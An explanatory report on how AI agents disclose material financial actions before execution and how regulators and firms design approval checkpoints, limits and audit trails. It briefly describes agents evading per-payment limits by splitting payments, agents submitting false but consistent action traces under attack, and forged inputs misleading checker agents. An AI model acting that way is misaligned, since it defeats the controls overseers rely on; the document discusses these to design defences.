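# What an AI agent should disclose before a material financial action, and how that disclosure is recorded for audit

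## What a pre-action disclosure is and who uses it

A pre-action disclosure is a structured statement that an AI agent, or the software around it, gives to a person before a payment, trade, credit decision or ledger entry goes ahead, while that person can still stop it. It sets out the proposed action, the data behind it, the company rules that apply and any checks that failed. An AI agent here means an AI system that pursues a goal by taking steps in other systems, such as sending a payment order to a bank, and not only by producing text. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for.

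In a survey of chief financial officers by PYMNTS, a trade publication on payments, 43% expected a high impact from AI agents that shift money between budgets as new cost figures arrive. About one in three expected the same from agents that recommend when to hold cash, pay early or delay a payment. According to PYMNTS, finance chiefs are cautious about agents that send payments rather than just recommend them, because an algorithm could then transfer millions to a supplier in an instant.

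*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) defines the subject by that power to act. It excludes even a sophisticated portfolio assistant that explains a risk report, but may include a simple script with authority over a wallet, because the script can move assets. *Agentic Payments* (Bundesbank, 2026), from Germany's central bank, describes the most autonomous agents, which choose the means of payment, the timing and the settlement route, and trigger the payment without new human authorisation. Such an agent acts within a mandate, which is authority that the principal grants in advance for a bounded class of actions, such as payments to one supplier up to a limit.

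Pre-action disclosures are for material financial actions, those whose size, irreversibility or effect on others is large enough to justify the interruption. Buying a bus ticket does not qualify. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that the Financial Stability Board, which sets standards for financial authorities worldwide, wants firms to define risk-based triggers for human approval.

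### One payment, from proposal to audit

An invented example makes the stages concrete. Its facts are these:

- A company's treasury agent, which helps to manage the company's cash and payments, proposes to pay a supplier's invoice of 180,000 euros.
- The supplier's bank account, as the company has it on file, changed six days ago.
- The agent last read the company's cash balance 19 hours ago.
- Company rules require two approvers for any payment above 100,000 euros.
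- Company rules also require a call-back to the supplier after any change of bank details.

The changed account is the main concern because it can be a sign of a common fraud. A criminal writes to a company in a supplier's name, gives new bank details, and waits for the next genuine invoice to fall due. The company then pays the correct amount to the criminal. Calling the supplier to confirm the change catches the fraud only if the caller uses a phone number the company held before the change, because the criminal may well have supplied a new number too.

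The agent reads the invoice, looks up the supplier's account, compares the amount with the cash balance and drafts a proposed payment order, which is not yet binding. Each policy check then tests the proposed action against a specific version of a named rule and is recorded as pass, fail or not run. Here, the amount triggers the two-approver rule, and the new bank account triggers the call-back rule. If nobody has called the supplier, the company has an exception, which is a failed or skipped check or a fact the rule does not cover. Someone must resolve the exception before the money is sent.

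At this stage the two approvers receive the disclosure. An approver is an identified person whose decision allows the action to proceed. The approvers need to learn facts from the disclosure such as whether the call-back has taken place. They can approve the payment, refuse it, or hold it until somebody makes the call. A person with the right authority can also override, which means proceeding against a check or recommendation, or stopping a payment that passed every check.

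Once both have approved, the company's payment system releases the order to the bank (execution), and the bank transfers the funds to the payee's bank (settlement). The company may be able to recall an ordinary transfer that has not yet settled. An instant euro transfer settles within about ten seconds, and getting the money back then depends on the payee and the payee's bank. A disclosure before execution is therefore much more useful than a prompt and honest report afterwards.

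The company then records the payment in its ledger and reconciles the entry with its bank statement. Months later, an auditor may select this payment from several thousand and try to reconstruct it. Securities trading follows a similar sequence. Gong describes how a quote becomes an order, then a trade, then a cleared obligation, which is settled and finally becomes an auditable record.

### Disclosure, explanation, log and audit trail

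Several kinds of record grow up around such a payment, and it is easy to take one for another.

Whether a statement counts as a disclosure depends on when it arrives and who reads it. An accurate page about the 180,000 euros, with the changed account in bold, is only a report if the approvers receive it ten minutes after the bank has settled the payment. Sending the same page before execution to a colleague who can't stop the payment is not much better.

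An explanation gives reasons. For the invoice, these might be that the goods arrived, the amount matches the order, and prompt payment avoids a late fee. All of this could be true and persuasive without mentioning the new bank account. A bad disclosure can therefore contain a good explanation, and an approver who finds the reasons convincing may be less inclined to ask what is missing. A bare list of facts and check results, however, can be an adequate disclosure with hardly any reasoning.

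A log is a list of timestamped events, such as the agent reading a balance or an approver pressing a button. Software writes logs continuously, mostly for engineers, and nobody reads them while deciding whether to pay. A log usually records that an approver approved, but often not what was on the approver's screen at that moment, which is what an investigator would most like to see.

An audit trail is a set of linked records from which a third party can reconstruct what the agent proposed, what the software checked, who approved it and what the bank carried out. A company can keep every log and still have no audit trail if the records aren't linked. For example, if the number that its treasury system gives to a payment never appears in the bank's records, an auditor has to match the two by amount and date, and may be unable to distinguish between two payments of 180,000 euros made on the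 same day.

With older automation, a company could sometimes fill gaps in its records by rerunning the program on the same inputs. This works less well with AI agents because, as the Bundesbank points out, they decide probabilistically, so their decisions are not always fully predictable or reproducible. If a rerun of the treasury agent produces a different proposal, the auditor learns little about the original one. The company therefore has to record the disclosure when the agent makes it.

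### Three readers

The approver has little time because other payments are waiting, and needs the few facts that could change the decision. In the example, these are the amount, the payee, the six-day-old bank account, the status of the call-back and the age of the cash balance. Adding forty more fields, even if all were correct, would make the disclosure less useful to the approver.

The customer or counterparty whom the action affects usually cannot stop it, and wants to know why it happened and whom to turn to. In the example this is the supplier, who goes unpaid if the 180,000 euros reach a criminal, and in lending it is the applicant. PYMNTS Intelligence's *Giving AI Credit*, a survey of 2,304 US consumers in August and September 2026, found that 79% thought it very important or essential for an agent to explain in plain language why it chose a particular offer or action. Recourse seems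 to matter as much as reasons. According to PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026), six banks including Bank of America, ING and NatWest reported that consumers are unsure whether they will be protected and whom to approach when things go wrong. In an October 2026 poll of 2,026 US adults by the fraud-prevention company SEON, reported in The Paypers' *SEON survey on consumer trust in AI agents*, half said human support after a problem would increase their trust, and 42% said the ability to reverse mistakes would.

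This reader should not see everything that the approver sees. A company has no reason to show a supplier its cash balance, and a bank that explains its fraud checks to every applicant helps some of them evade those checks.

The auditor is the last to use the disclosure, sometimes by a year or more, and has no stake in whether the payment was a good idea. Gong lists what somebody must be able to establish afterwards: who authorised the action, what mandate constrained it, which counterparty the agent selected, whether the service arrived, and how to reconstruct the whole transaction. An auditor cannot take the agent's account as proof of any of this, and so looks for an independent record, written by a system the agent does not control, such as the bank's payment log. The auditor uses the disclosure mainly as evidence of what the approvers were shown.

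### Separation of duties and two-person approval

Since long before AI, companies have split the handling of money so that no single person can both make an error or commit fraud and conceal it. The usual division separates four duties: authorising a transaction, handling the money, recording the transaction, and reconciling the records with an outside source such as a bank statement. A clerk who can both edit supplier bank details and release payments can pay himself, and if he also keeps the ledger, he can hide the payment.

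Two-person approval applies the idea to a single transaction. Banks call this the four-eyes principle, or maker and checker. One person prepares the payment, and another examines and releases it. For large sums, a company may require two checkers, as in the example. The paper a clerk used to give the signatory, with the invoice attached, was a kind of pre-action disclosure. A call-back applies the same principle, except that the supplier does the second check.

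The protection depends on the checkers being independent of each other, and a little arithmetic shows how much. Take some made-up rates. Suppose that each approver overlooks a suspicious bank change one time in ten even when the disclosure mentions it. If their lapses are independent, both overlook it one time in a hundred. Now suppose that the disclosure itself omits the change one time in twenty, and that the approvers look at nothing else. The chance that the change slips through becomes

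0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01 ≈ 0.06,

about six times as high as before. A third approver brings it down only to about 0.051, and no number of further approvers can bring it below 0.05. Extra signatures protect against careless readers. They do nothing about an omission that every reader shares, and for that the company needs a check that does not pass through the agent, such as software that compares the bank account with last month's and raises the flag itself.

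An agent can also undo separation of duties without anyone deciding that it should. To be useful, a treasury agent may get access to the invoice inbox, the supplier file, the bank portal and the ledger, which the company had assigned to different people. Adding a second agent as a checker helps less than it appears to if both run on the same model and read the same inbox, because a forged letter that misleads one may well mislead the other.

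### How far agents act with money in late 2026

Estimates of agent use in finance from surveys published in 2026 range from 5% to 52%, depending on what the surveys count. The 52% figure comes from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), which surveyed 352 financial firms between October 2025 and January 2026 and found 29% piloting agentic AI and 23% at a more mature stage. That figure covers adoption for any purpose, and the most common uses of AI in the survey were internal ones such as process automation, data visualisation and software engineering.

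Reported use of AI agents is much lower for handling money itself. PYMNTS's *Finance Embraces Gen AI but Stops Short of Autonomous Cash Management* (2026) reports that 5% of finance teams use agentic AI for cash flow management, the task closest to the treasury example, compared with 6% in 2025. Over the same year, the share using generative AI for that work, mostly for drafting and analysis, rose from 16% to 80%. In asset management, 5% of firms in a 2026 survey said they gave AI autonomous or semi-autonomous authority over investment recommendations or trades, a figure European Central Bank president Christine Lagarde cited in a speech covered in The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks*. The Paypers' *Mastercard and OpenAI sign agentic commerce partnership* reports that Mastercard's management, on its third-quarter earnings call, described agent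 transactions as being in their "early days" and not yet significant overall, though growing week on week.

Consumers are much more willing to let an agent look for products than to let it pay for them. PYMNTS reported in September 2026 that half of Americans had made a retail purchase with AI's help, but it put the share willing to let an agent both shop and pay at 24%. Visa's survey of 2,000 US consumers in January and February found that 38% were comfortable with AI completing a purchase autonomously and 60% would allow no spending without prior approval, according to The Paypers' *Visa B2AI report*. Greater familiarity with AI has not clearly reduced this reluctance. In PYMNTS Intelligence's *The Money Prompt*, interest in letting AI manage one's money directly fell from 20% in autumn 2025 to 16% in July–September 2026.

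By contrast, ConsumerAffairs' *Survey shows most Americans would trust AI to shop for them* reports that 69% would let AI buy something without approving the individual transaction. The marketing agency Croud commissioned that poll and announced the result without detailed field dates or a margin of error. The question was also easy to say yes to, because the 69% includes anyone who would let an agent reorder washing powder. The lower figures look like the better guide to material sums, and Visa, which stands to gain from agent payments, had no obvious reason to understate demand.

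Businesses seem to prefer limits on AI-initiated payments to refusing them altogether. *What businesses really think about agentic payments* (2026), by the payments company GoCardless, reports a survey of 300 UK businesses about accepting payments that AI initiates for their customers. Of these businesses, 40% wanted to approve every payment action themselves, and another 21% would accept recurring permissions with a cap, which are effectively mandates. When asked what an agent should never do without explicit approval, 28% named changing the payee or bank details.

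## Deciding when an agent must stop and disclose

An agent saves its company little work if it stops before every action, but it has to stop before some of them so that someone can read the disclosure before the action happens. The company has to decide which actions are material enough to interrupt. Accountants and securities lawyers have worked on the meaning of "material" for decades, although to answer a slightly different question.

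### Materiality in accounting and securities law

US securities law takes its test for materiality from the Supreme Court's 1976 decision in *TSC Industries v. Northway*. An omitted fact is material if a reasonable shareholder would be substantially likely to find it important when voting. A fact that would significantly alter the "total mix" of information meets this test even if it would not change the vote. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Court applied the test to people trading shares, and to events that may never happen, such as a merger still under negotiation. Whether such an event is material depends on how likely it is and how much it would matter to the company.

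Neither decision sets a numerical threshold. Accountants often start from a rule of thumb, such as 5% of profit. In Staff Accounting Bulletin 99 (1999), the staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission accepted this as a first step but not as the only one. A smaller misstatement can still be material if it turns a loss into a profit or hides a breach of a loan agreement or an unlawful transaction. Companies must consider misstatements both individually and together, because several small errors can add up to a material one.

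A percentage is an even worse test for live payments. Suppose the company in the treasury example makes a profit of 10 million euros a year, so 5% of profit is 500,000 euros. Losing the whole 180,000 euros to a criminal would cost 1.8% of profit, and investors might never need to hear of it, but the approvers would certainly want to know about the changed bank account. A transfer of 2 million euros between two of the company's own accounts equals 20% of profit, yet the treasurer can reverse it the same afternoon.

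The two settings also differ because a company can correct a material error in its accounts by restating them, but it can't correct a mistaken payment that way once the payment has settled.

### Tests for a live action

Amount is still the obvious place to begin, since software can compare two numbers without any judgement. The transfer between the company's own accounts shows why the agent must also consider reversibility, meaning how much the company would fail to get back and by when it would have to notice the mistake. An accountant can cancel a wrong ledger entry with a correcting one, at least until a lender or a tax office has relied on the figures, but the company has about ten seconds to catch a mistaken instant transfer.

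Both of these measure harm to the company, but some actions mostly harm other people. If a bank's agent wrongly refuses a 2,000-euro loan, the bank loses a little interest, while the applicant may lose the car she needs to get to work. A threshold in euros would let the agent make nearly all such refusals without stopping to disclose them.

Novelty matters because a first payment to a new account is much more likely to be wrong than a second payment of the same size. A company's written rules are also weakest in new situations, because whoever wrote them had other cases in mind.

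A company also has to decide who or what applies these tests. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft, propose five tiers of autonomy, numbered T0 to T4. At the lowest two, the agent only makes suggestions or helps with single steps. The other three differ in what makes the agent stop:

- At T2, a person approves every material action and sees the specific resource that it will affect. A loan agent, for instance, gathers credit and income data but pauses before each write to the bank's systems.
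- At T3, the agent handles the whole task and asks for help when it is uncertain or when it meets a defined hazard. The example is an agent that closes low-scoring trading alerts and passes on any that involve a restricted security.
- At T4, the agent acts with no approval at the time, and software blocks anything outside its limits. Card-fraud systems that decline a payment within milliseconds already work like this.

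Hsu and colleagues place the main risk of T3 in the handoff from agent to person, but for a treasury agent the danger is that no handoff happens. If the agent never compares the supplier's new account with the old one, it has no reason to be uncertain, so it doesn't ask. Requiring the agent to stop for defined hazards is therefore safer here than relying on it to stop when it is uncertain, provided that separate software checks for those hazards.

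### Singapore's SAFR paper

The most detailed public proposal for such software is *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR). The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published it with banks and technology firms on 3 July 2026. "Runtime" means the moment when an agent tries to act, as opposed to the months of testing beforehand. MAS wants to address agents that work faster than people can practically oversee, according to Xinhua's *Singapore unveils safeguards framework for AI agents in finance* (2026). The MAS announcement, which Caproasia reprints in *Singapore MAS, Financial Institutions & Fintechs Released White Paper on Safeguards* (2026), describes checkpoints that verify and record each proposed action before the agent carries it out.

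Boksic (2026), in *SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle*, reports that the 22-page paper has eight industry co-authors, including HSBC, J.P. Morgan Chase, Mastercard and Visa. He writes for Treblle, which sells software for monitoring API calls (messages that one program sends to make another do something), so he has a commercial interest in the claim that SAFR depends on such monitoring. His article is still the most detailed published reading of the paper.

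Boksic lists three gaps in existing controls. Banks test models before deployment and audit them afterwards, but nothing checks each action as it happens. When an agent refers a case to a person, the referral is often an email or a flag on a dashboard, with no deadline and no audit record. Each institution has also built its own safeguards, which do not work with other institutions' safeguards.

#### The governance envelope

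SAFR's answer to these gaps starts with a pre-action disclosure called the governance envelope. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* describes it as a single structured record of what the agent intends to do, why, and on what evidence. According to Boksic, its fields include "action", which holds the action's type, scope and parameters, and "action trace", which holds the tool calls the agent made, the data it retrieved and the checks it performed.

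For the supplier's invoice, the action field would hold a payment order, the amount (180,000 euros) and the payee's account number. The trace would show that the agent read the invoice, looked up the account and had read the cash balance 19 hours earlier. It would contain no record of a call-back, but a reader would have to notice that it was missing.

According to Fintech News Singapore, an institution can produce envelopes through a native integration, in which the agent itself writes the record before each action, or through a gateway, in which separate software intercepts the agent's outgoing calls. The choice affects how reliable the envelope is. Boksic reports the paper's caveat that a sophisticated attack could lead an agent to declare a false but internally consistent trace. A gateway captures the order the agent actually sent but not its reasons, so a bank that wants the reasons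 and an outside check on the facts probably needs both methods.

#### Identity, controls and the decision

The envelope then passes through four components, which Rajah & Tann Asia sets out:

1. *Agent identity.* Software matches the action to a registered agent before it evaluates anything else.
2. *Controls repository.* This is the institution's rulebook, drawn from law, company policy, product rules and the mandates that users have given.
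3. *Disposition engine.* This component tests the action against the relevant rules and settles on one of four outcomes.
4. *Audit log.* Each decision goes into a tamper-evident record, to which the system can only add.

The repository contains two kinds of rule. Boksic explains that generic controls, such as authorisation checks and exposure limits, give the same answer every time, while AI-specific controls, such as checks on whether the evidence in the envelope is good enough, often yield only a probability. The log records the envelope as the agent submitted it, the mandate, the rules applied, the outcome and the basis for it, and the time each stage took.

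The four outcomes are deny, escalate, auto-execute and observe. In the treasury setting they might work out as follows:

- *Deny:* an unregistered agent submits the order, or the mandate does not cover payments to suppliers at all. The payment does not go ahead.
- *Escalate:* the 180,000-euro payment goes to the approvers, since it needs two signatures and nobody has called the supplier.
- *Auto-execute:* the agent pays a regular electricity bill of 400 euros to an account that the company has used for years.
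- *Observe:* a payment of 3,000 euros is within the mandate but comes at an odd hour. The system lets it through and flags it for monitoring.

Only escalation shows a disclosure to a person who can still stop the action. Observation flags the action afterwards, which is useful for a ledger entry that someone can correct the next morning but nearly useless for an instant payment to a thief. An institution that uses "observe" for doubtful cases should first check whether the action is reversible.

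That is one of five factors SAFR uses to calibrate the outcome, according to Boksic. The others are financial materiality, the severity of the effect on customers, regulatory sensitivity, and novelty or anomaly. He points out that software can detect an anomaly only by comparison with a record of normal behaviour, so detection is least reliable when an agent is newly installed and its behaviour is least familiar.

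The institution still has to decide how to combine the factors, and a simple average would be a mistake. On a scale of 1 to 5, an instant payment of 5,000 euros to a supplier whose account details changed yesterday might score 1 for amount, customer impact and regulatory sensitivity, but 5 for irreversibility and novelty. The average is 2.6, so an institution that escalates only averages of 3 or more would let the payment through, even though it looks like fraud. To avoid this, the institution can require escalation whenever certain pairs of factors both score high, whatever the average.

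#### Status and early use

SAFR is not regulatory guidance. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) says the paper neither sets nor anticipates supervisory expectations. Charltons Quantum, another law firm, doubts that this will last. Its *Singapore* notes that MAS's earlier AI frameworks, beginning with its 2018 fairness and ethics principles, also started as voluntary work with industry and now shape its conversations with the firms it supervises. Charltons Quantum advises firms to assume that inspectors will ask about SAFR. The pattern is real, but the prediction comes from a firm that advises on compliance, and MAS has not confirmed it.

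Industry members have applied the framework in payments and treasury, wealth management, and client engagement. Fintech News Singapore lists use cases from Mastercard, Ant International, Visa, Circle, Manulife, and OCBC with Bank of Singapore. The framework's contributors and their partners are describing their own projects, so these use cases show that firms can build such a checkpoint, but not how many bad payments it stops.

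### What the Financial Stability Board and IMDA ask for

SAFR and the Financial Stability Board (FSB) both leave each institution to set its own thresholds. The FSB's June draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), offers a menu of 12 practices and is not intended to create an international standard. One practice ties human oversight to the materiality, risk, autonomy, complexity and explainability of each use of AI. In the draft, the FSB also asked for human approval of high-risk actions, such as transactions above certain thresholds, according to Khaleej Times' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026).

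The FSB published the final version on 15 October. CNA reports that the FSB strengthened the parts on agents after comments on the draft and growing interest from financial institutions. Besides the risk-based triggers for human approval, the final text describes more intensive oversight as critical in higher-risk uses. InfoCom's Greek report *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026) describes these triggers as specific conditions that each institution defines from the risks of the application. It also correctly places the link between oversight and materiality in the final text, but the June draft already had it. The final version adds the demand that firms write the triggers down.

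The FSB also dropped a suggestion that firms treat AI systems as "synthetic employees". The final text warns that agents don't reason like humans and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. This matters for approval limits, because a company that lets a junior employee pay up to 5,000 euros also relies on her to speak up about a strange invoice for 4,000. If an agent won't reliably do that, the company has to set explicit triggers for strange cases or lower the agent's limit.

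Triggers also go out of date. According to the final report, as quoted in PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026), agents' actions and capabilities can change over time, especially with new tools or prompts. Hsu and colleagues make the same point about their reliability profiles, which a model update or wider access rights can invalidate. A company that set its payment limit after testing one model has no good reason to keep the same limit for the next model.

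The FSB's approach assesses the materiality of a use case, at inception and periodically afterwards, rather than of each action. A bank might reasonably classify a tool that matches invoices to orders as low in materiality, yet the same tool could one day propose correcting a 900,000-euro entry. The classification determines how closely the bank should watch the tool in general, but the bank still needs a test for individual actions.

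The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), comes closer to that level, and it covers all industries, not only finance. Version 1.5, from May 2026, asks organisations to define checkpoints that require human approval, such as before high-stakes or irreversible actions. It describes four levels of human involvement, ranging from a human who reviews every action to one who only observes. Between these are two levels at which the agent needs approval for some actions. When agent and human collaborate, the agent needs approval at significant steps, such as before making a payment. When the agent operates and the human approves, it needs approval only at critical steps, such as a payment above a predefined amount.

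IMDA accepts that continuous human oversight of everything agents do becomes impractical at scale. It also recommends auditing human approvals, because people tend to trust automated recommendations too readily. None of this guidance specifies what the predefined amount should be.

US banks have less guidance to follow. In April 2026 the federal banking agencies revised their guidance on managing model risk, but Hsu and colleagues report that the new text does not cover generative or agentic AI.

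### Confirmation rules inside the model

Under all these proposals, the institution decides when an agent must stop. The companies that develop AI models also train them to stop on their own. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, asks them to limit side effects, especially irreversible ones, and to check with the user when approval is in doubt. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, from January 2026, is more explicit about the drawback of stopping for human input, which can waste a lot of time on long tasks. It encourages Claude to keep working where it can by making its choices clear and reversible, but says a pause is most likely to be worth the delay just before a potentially destructive action.

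Tests can measure how often models follow such rules. OpenAI published an early one in its January 2025 system card for Operator, an agent that used a web browser on the user's behalf. (A system card is a developer's report on the testing of a new model or product.) OpenAI gave Operator 607 tasks in 20 categories of potentially harmful action, such as completing a purchase or sending an email. On average, Operator asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases where it should have.

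That result is decent for a shopping assistant but poor for a payment control. If an agent took 1,000 actions that needed confirmation and matched this average, about 80 would go through unconfirmed. An average over 20 categories can also hide a weak score in one of them. The figure measures only missed confirmations, so an agent that asked about everything would score 100%, even though its user would soon stop reading the questions.

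OpenAI has since replaced Operator, so its score does not show how the models of late 2026 perform. The test design is still worth copying, with some changes. A company could assemble several hundred past payments, mark the ones its own policy would have stopped, and run the agent on them in a copy of its systems. It should count both missed and needless stops, and vary the wording of the task, since an instruction such as "clear all overdue invoices today" might make an agent less likely to pause.

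Even a very good score would not justify relying on the model alone. The model's tendency to ask is most valuable in cases that nobody anticipated when writing the rules. For foreseeable cases, such as a changed bank account, a fixed rule in separate software takes little effort to add and doesn't depend on how the task is phrased. IMDA similarly distinguishes structural or rule-based controls from those that exist only in the agent's prompt.

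### An expected-loss rule

The predefined amount remains open, and a short calculation gives at least a starting point. Let *p* be the probability that a proposed payment is wrong, *L* the loss if it is, *c* the chance that a reviewer catches the error, and *R* the cost of a review. Without a review, the company expects to lose *p × L*. With one, it expects to lose *p × L × (1 − c)* and also pays *R*. The review is worthwhile when

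*p × L × c > R*.

Suppose that 0.4% of the agent's payments are wrong, that a reviewer catches 60% of the errors, and that a review costs 15 euros of staff time and delay. If the company would lose the whole amount of a wrong payment, the break-even is

15 ÷ (0.004 × 0.60) = 6,250 euros.

The agent should go ahead below that threshold and stop and disclose above it. For the 180,000-euro invoice, a review saves 432 euros on average and costs 15 euros, even before anyone considers the changed account.

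The threshold moves a great deal when the circumstances change, as these made-up cases show:

| Case | Error probability | Share of amount lost | Chance of catching the error | Break-even payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary payment | 0.4% | 100% | 60% | 6,250 euros |
| Payment the company can mostly recover | 0.4% | 20% | 60% | 31,250 euros |
| Recently changed bank account | 5% | 100% | 60% | 500 euros |
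| Disclosure that omits key facts | 0.4% | 100% | 20% | 18,750 euros |

An action's reversibility affects how much money an error would cost, and its novelty affects how likely an error is. A single limit in euros works poorly because it ignores both. The same company would want to stop a 600-euro payment to a new account but let through a 30,000-euro payment that it can mostly recover.

The last row of the table seems perverse because the formula gives fewer reviews when reviewers catch fewer errors, and none at a catch rate of zero. Taken literally, this means a company could use poor disclosures to justify abandoning review. The sensible response to a low catch rate is to improve the disclosure. Under the same assumptions, raising the catch rate from 20% to 60% on a 180,000-euro payment is worth 288 euros. The catch rate also depends on the threshold, because approvers who see too many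 requests read each one less carefully.

The rule can also show when a second approver is worth the cost. If the first approver misses 40% of errors and the second independently catches 60% of those, the second approval pays for itself when 0.004 × 0.40 × 0.60 × *L* exceeds 15 euros, that is, when *L* exceeds 15,625 euros. The example company requires two approvals only above 100,000 euros. Either its ordinary payments go wrong much less often than 0.4% of the time, or it doubts that its second approver is independent, or it set the threshold without doing this calculation.

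The result is only a rough guide, partly because the error probability is hard to estimate. If the company checked 1,000 past payments and found four errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1% to 1%, which puts the break-even between roughly 2,400 and 23,000 euros. The calculation also treats a loss of 180,000 euros as thirty times as bad as a loss of 6,000, which is wrong for a company with 200,000 euros in the bank. Its agent should be quicker to stop before payments that could bankrupt the company.

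The formula leaves out harm to others unless the bank deliberately includes it. For the wrongly refused loan, *L* is close to zero if the bank counts only its own money, so the formula would never trigger a review. The bank has to either include the applicant's loss in *L* or set a separate trigger for such decisions. A separate trigger seems better to me than inventing a price for the applicant's loss, though both choices implicitly put a price on it.

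Criminals also adapt to the company's limit. Someone who learns that the agent stops at 6,250 euros will send invoices for 6,100, so errors will be more common than average just below the limit. Sending a random sample of smaller payments to a reviewer helps deter this and keeps the estimate of *p* up to date.

### Split payments and cumulative limits

An easier way to get around a per-payment limit is to split the payment. Thirty payments of 6,000 euros add up to the same 180,000, and each is below the 6,250 limit. This can happen without a criminal being involved, since a supplier may invoice each delivery separately, or an agent told to avoid delays may find that smaller orders go through faster.

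The expected-loss rule gives the wrong result here if the company applies it to each payment separately. Reviewing one 6,000-euro payment saves 14.40 euros on average and costs 15, so under the rule the review isn't worthwhile. But all thirty payments go to the same bank account, and if it belongs to a criminal, all of them are wrong. One review of the account therefore protects the whole sum, saving 432 euros on average for the same 15 euros.

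A cumulative limit fixes this by testing the running total. Before each payment, software adds the new amount to everything the agent has sent to the same account since a person last reviewed it, and stops the agent if the sum exceeds the limit. With a limit of 6,250 euros, the software allows the first payment of 6,000 euros and stops the agent before the second. SEC staff ask companies to add up their small misstatements for the same reason.

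If the total paid to an account resets on the first of each month, the agent can send 6,000 euros on 31 January and 6,000 more the next day. A rolling 30-day window prevents this, but still allows 6,000 euros every 31 days, or about 70,000 euros a year. Resetting the total only after a human review avoids both problems, but requires more reviews for regular suppliers, for whom the company can justify a higher limit. A limit per account also fails against a criminal with thirty accounts, so the company needs another limit on the agent's total spending. Some businesses in GoCardless's survey would accept recurring permissions with a cap, which is a similar control.

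Payments still in progress must also count toward the total. Suppose the limit is 10,000 euros, the total stands at 3,000, and two agents each propose a payment of 5,000 at the same moment. Each check calculates a new total of 8,000 and passes. Both payments go out, and the real total is 13,000. To prevent this, the software has to check and update the total in one step, so that the second check includes the first payment.

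*Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a system of this kind, MasuGate, which sits between agents and the services they use. It reduces each request to a principal, an action, its arguments and a key that identifies repeated requests. It then evaluates the policy and commits the change to the shared record in the same path. The agent receives the result rather than a permission it could use later, when the total may have changed. A denied request leaves a record but has no other effect.

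When a cumulative limit stops an agent, the disclosure has to show the running total and the earlier payments that make it up. Without them, a request to approve 6,000 euros for a known supplier looks routine, even if it is the thirtieth that month.

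## Stating the action, the data behind it and the age of that data

When an agent stops before a payment, the approver needs to know what will happen if she agrees. A full statement of the treasury agent's payment might look like this, with an invented balance, fee and schedule to complete the example:

| Item | In the example |
|---|---|
| Amount and currency | 180,000 euros |
| Payee | The supplier, under its registered name |
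| Destination account | The full account number, on file for six days, next to the number it replaced |
| Timing | Instant transfer on Tuesday at 15:00; the invoice is due on Friday |
| Fees | 10 euros, which the company pays |
| What the company cannot undo | The whole transfer, from about ten seconds after release |
| Effect on balances | The company's account falls from 260,000 to 80,000 euros |

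Other actions need other items. A trade needs the position before and after it, and a ledger entry needs the change in reported profit.

The statement must describe the action's effect because the command often doesn't show it. The treasury agent's command may contain only a supplier number, an invoice number and an instruction to pay. The payment system looks up the bank account when it runs the command, so the same command could pay the supplier one week and a criminal the next. Similarly, an order to sell 5,000 shares is routine if a fund owns 8,000, but if the fund owns 3,000, the order leaves it owing 2,000 shares that it must buy later at an unknown price.

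The disclosure should take the amount and account number from the order that the payment system will execute. If the model retypes them, the approver may read one account number while the order contains another. *A Novel Hierarchical Multi-Agent System for Payments Using LLMs* (2026) describes a design in which the software stores payment details once and every later step fetches them from there.

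### Citibank's payment to Revlon's lenders

Three people at Citibank and its contractor approved a payment on 11 August 2020 without realising that it would send out about $894 million too much. Citibank administered a $1.8 billion loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, passing Revlon's payments on to the lenders. That day it meant to pass on $7.8 million in interest. Dickinson Law's *“Bank Error in Your Favor” Only Works in Monopoly* (2022) explains that the bank's loan software, Flexcube, could process the transaction only as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan. Staff therefore had to direct the principal to an internal "wash account" to keep it in the bank.

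In its February 2021 findings, the trial court described what went wrong. Keeping the principal in the bank meant entering the wash account in three fields, called "front", "fund" and "principal". The employee who prepared the payment filled in only "principal". A second person checked the entry and a senior manager gave final approval, and both also believed that one field was enough. Flexcube then displayed a warning that funds would leave the bank and asked whether to continue, but it did not show the amount.

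The warning couldn't help them because the interest they intended to pay was also supposed to leave the bank. A line stating that $894 million of principal would go to outside lenders would have been true only of the mistaken payment.

Citibank recovered about $385 million from the recipients, according to a case summary by Midpage (2022), a legal research service. The trial court ruled that the other lenders could keep roughly $500 million, but an appeals court overturned that decision in September 2022.

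Faegre Drinker's *Banks urged to create payment notice standards after 900m transfer error* reports that the trial court also suggested a remedy. A bank could send lenders a notice before each payment, giving the exact amount and stating that it covers interest only, so that they would recognise an overpayment. The same kind of notice would help approvers even more, provided that software takes the amount from the outgoing order. If a person types in the intended amount, the notice will show that amount even when the order is for a different one.

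### Dynamic linking and fees

European payment law already requires a short statement of this kind. Under the "dynamic linking" rule in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389*, a payment firm must make the payer aware of the amount and the payee. The payer then authenticates with two elements, such as a phone and a fingerprint, which generates a code that works only for that amount and payee. The firm must also protect the information on the payer's screen against tampering, though the European Banking Authority notes that the regulation does not require a particular technical method.

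The rule stops malware that alters a payment after the payer has looked at it. It doesn't protect a payer who has already accepted a criminal's account as the supplier's, because the code correctly matches the payment she agreed to. The protection is weaker still for batches, because the code covers only the total and the list of payees. On a literal reading of the rule, someone could move 50,000 euros from one payee on the list to another without invalidating the code.

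A company also can't assume that the rule applies to its agent. The exemptions include payments to payees on a list of trusted beneficiaries and payments made through dedicated corporate processes that the authorities consider at least as secure. A treasury agent may well use such a process, so the company should build the same protection into its own approvals and tie each approval to the exact terms the approver saw.

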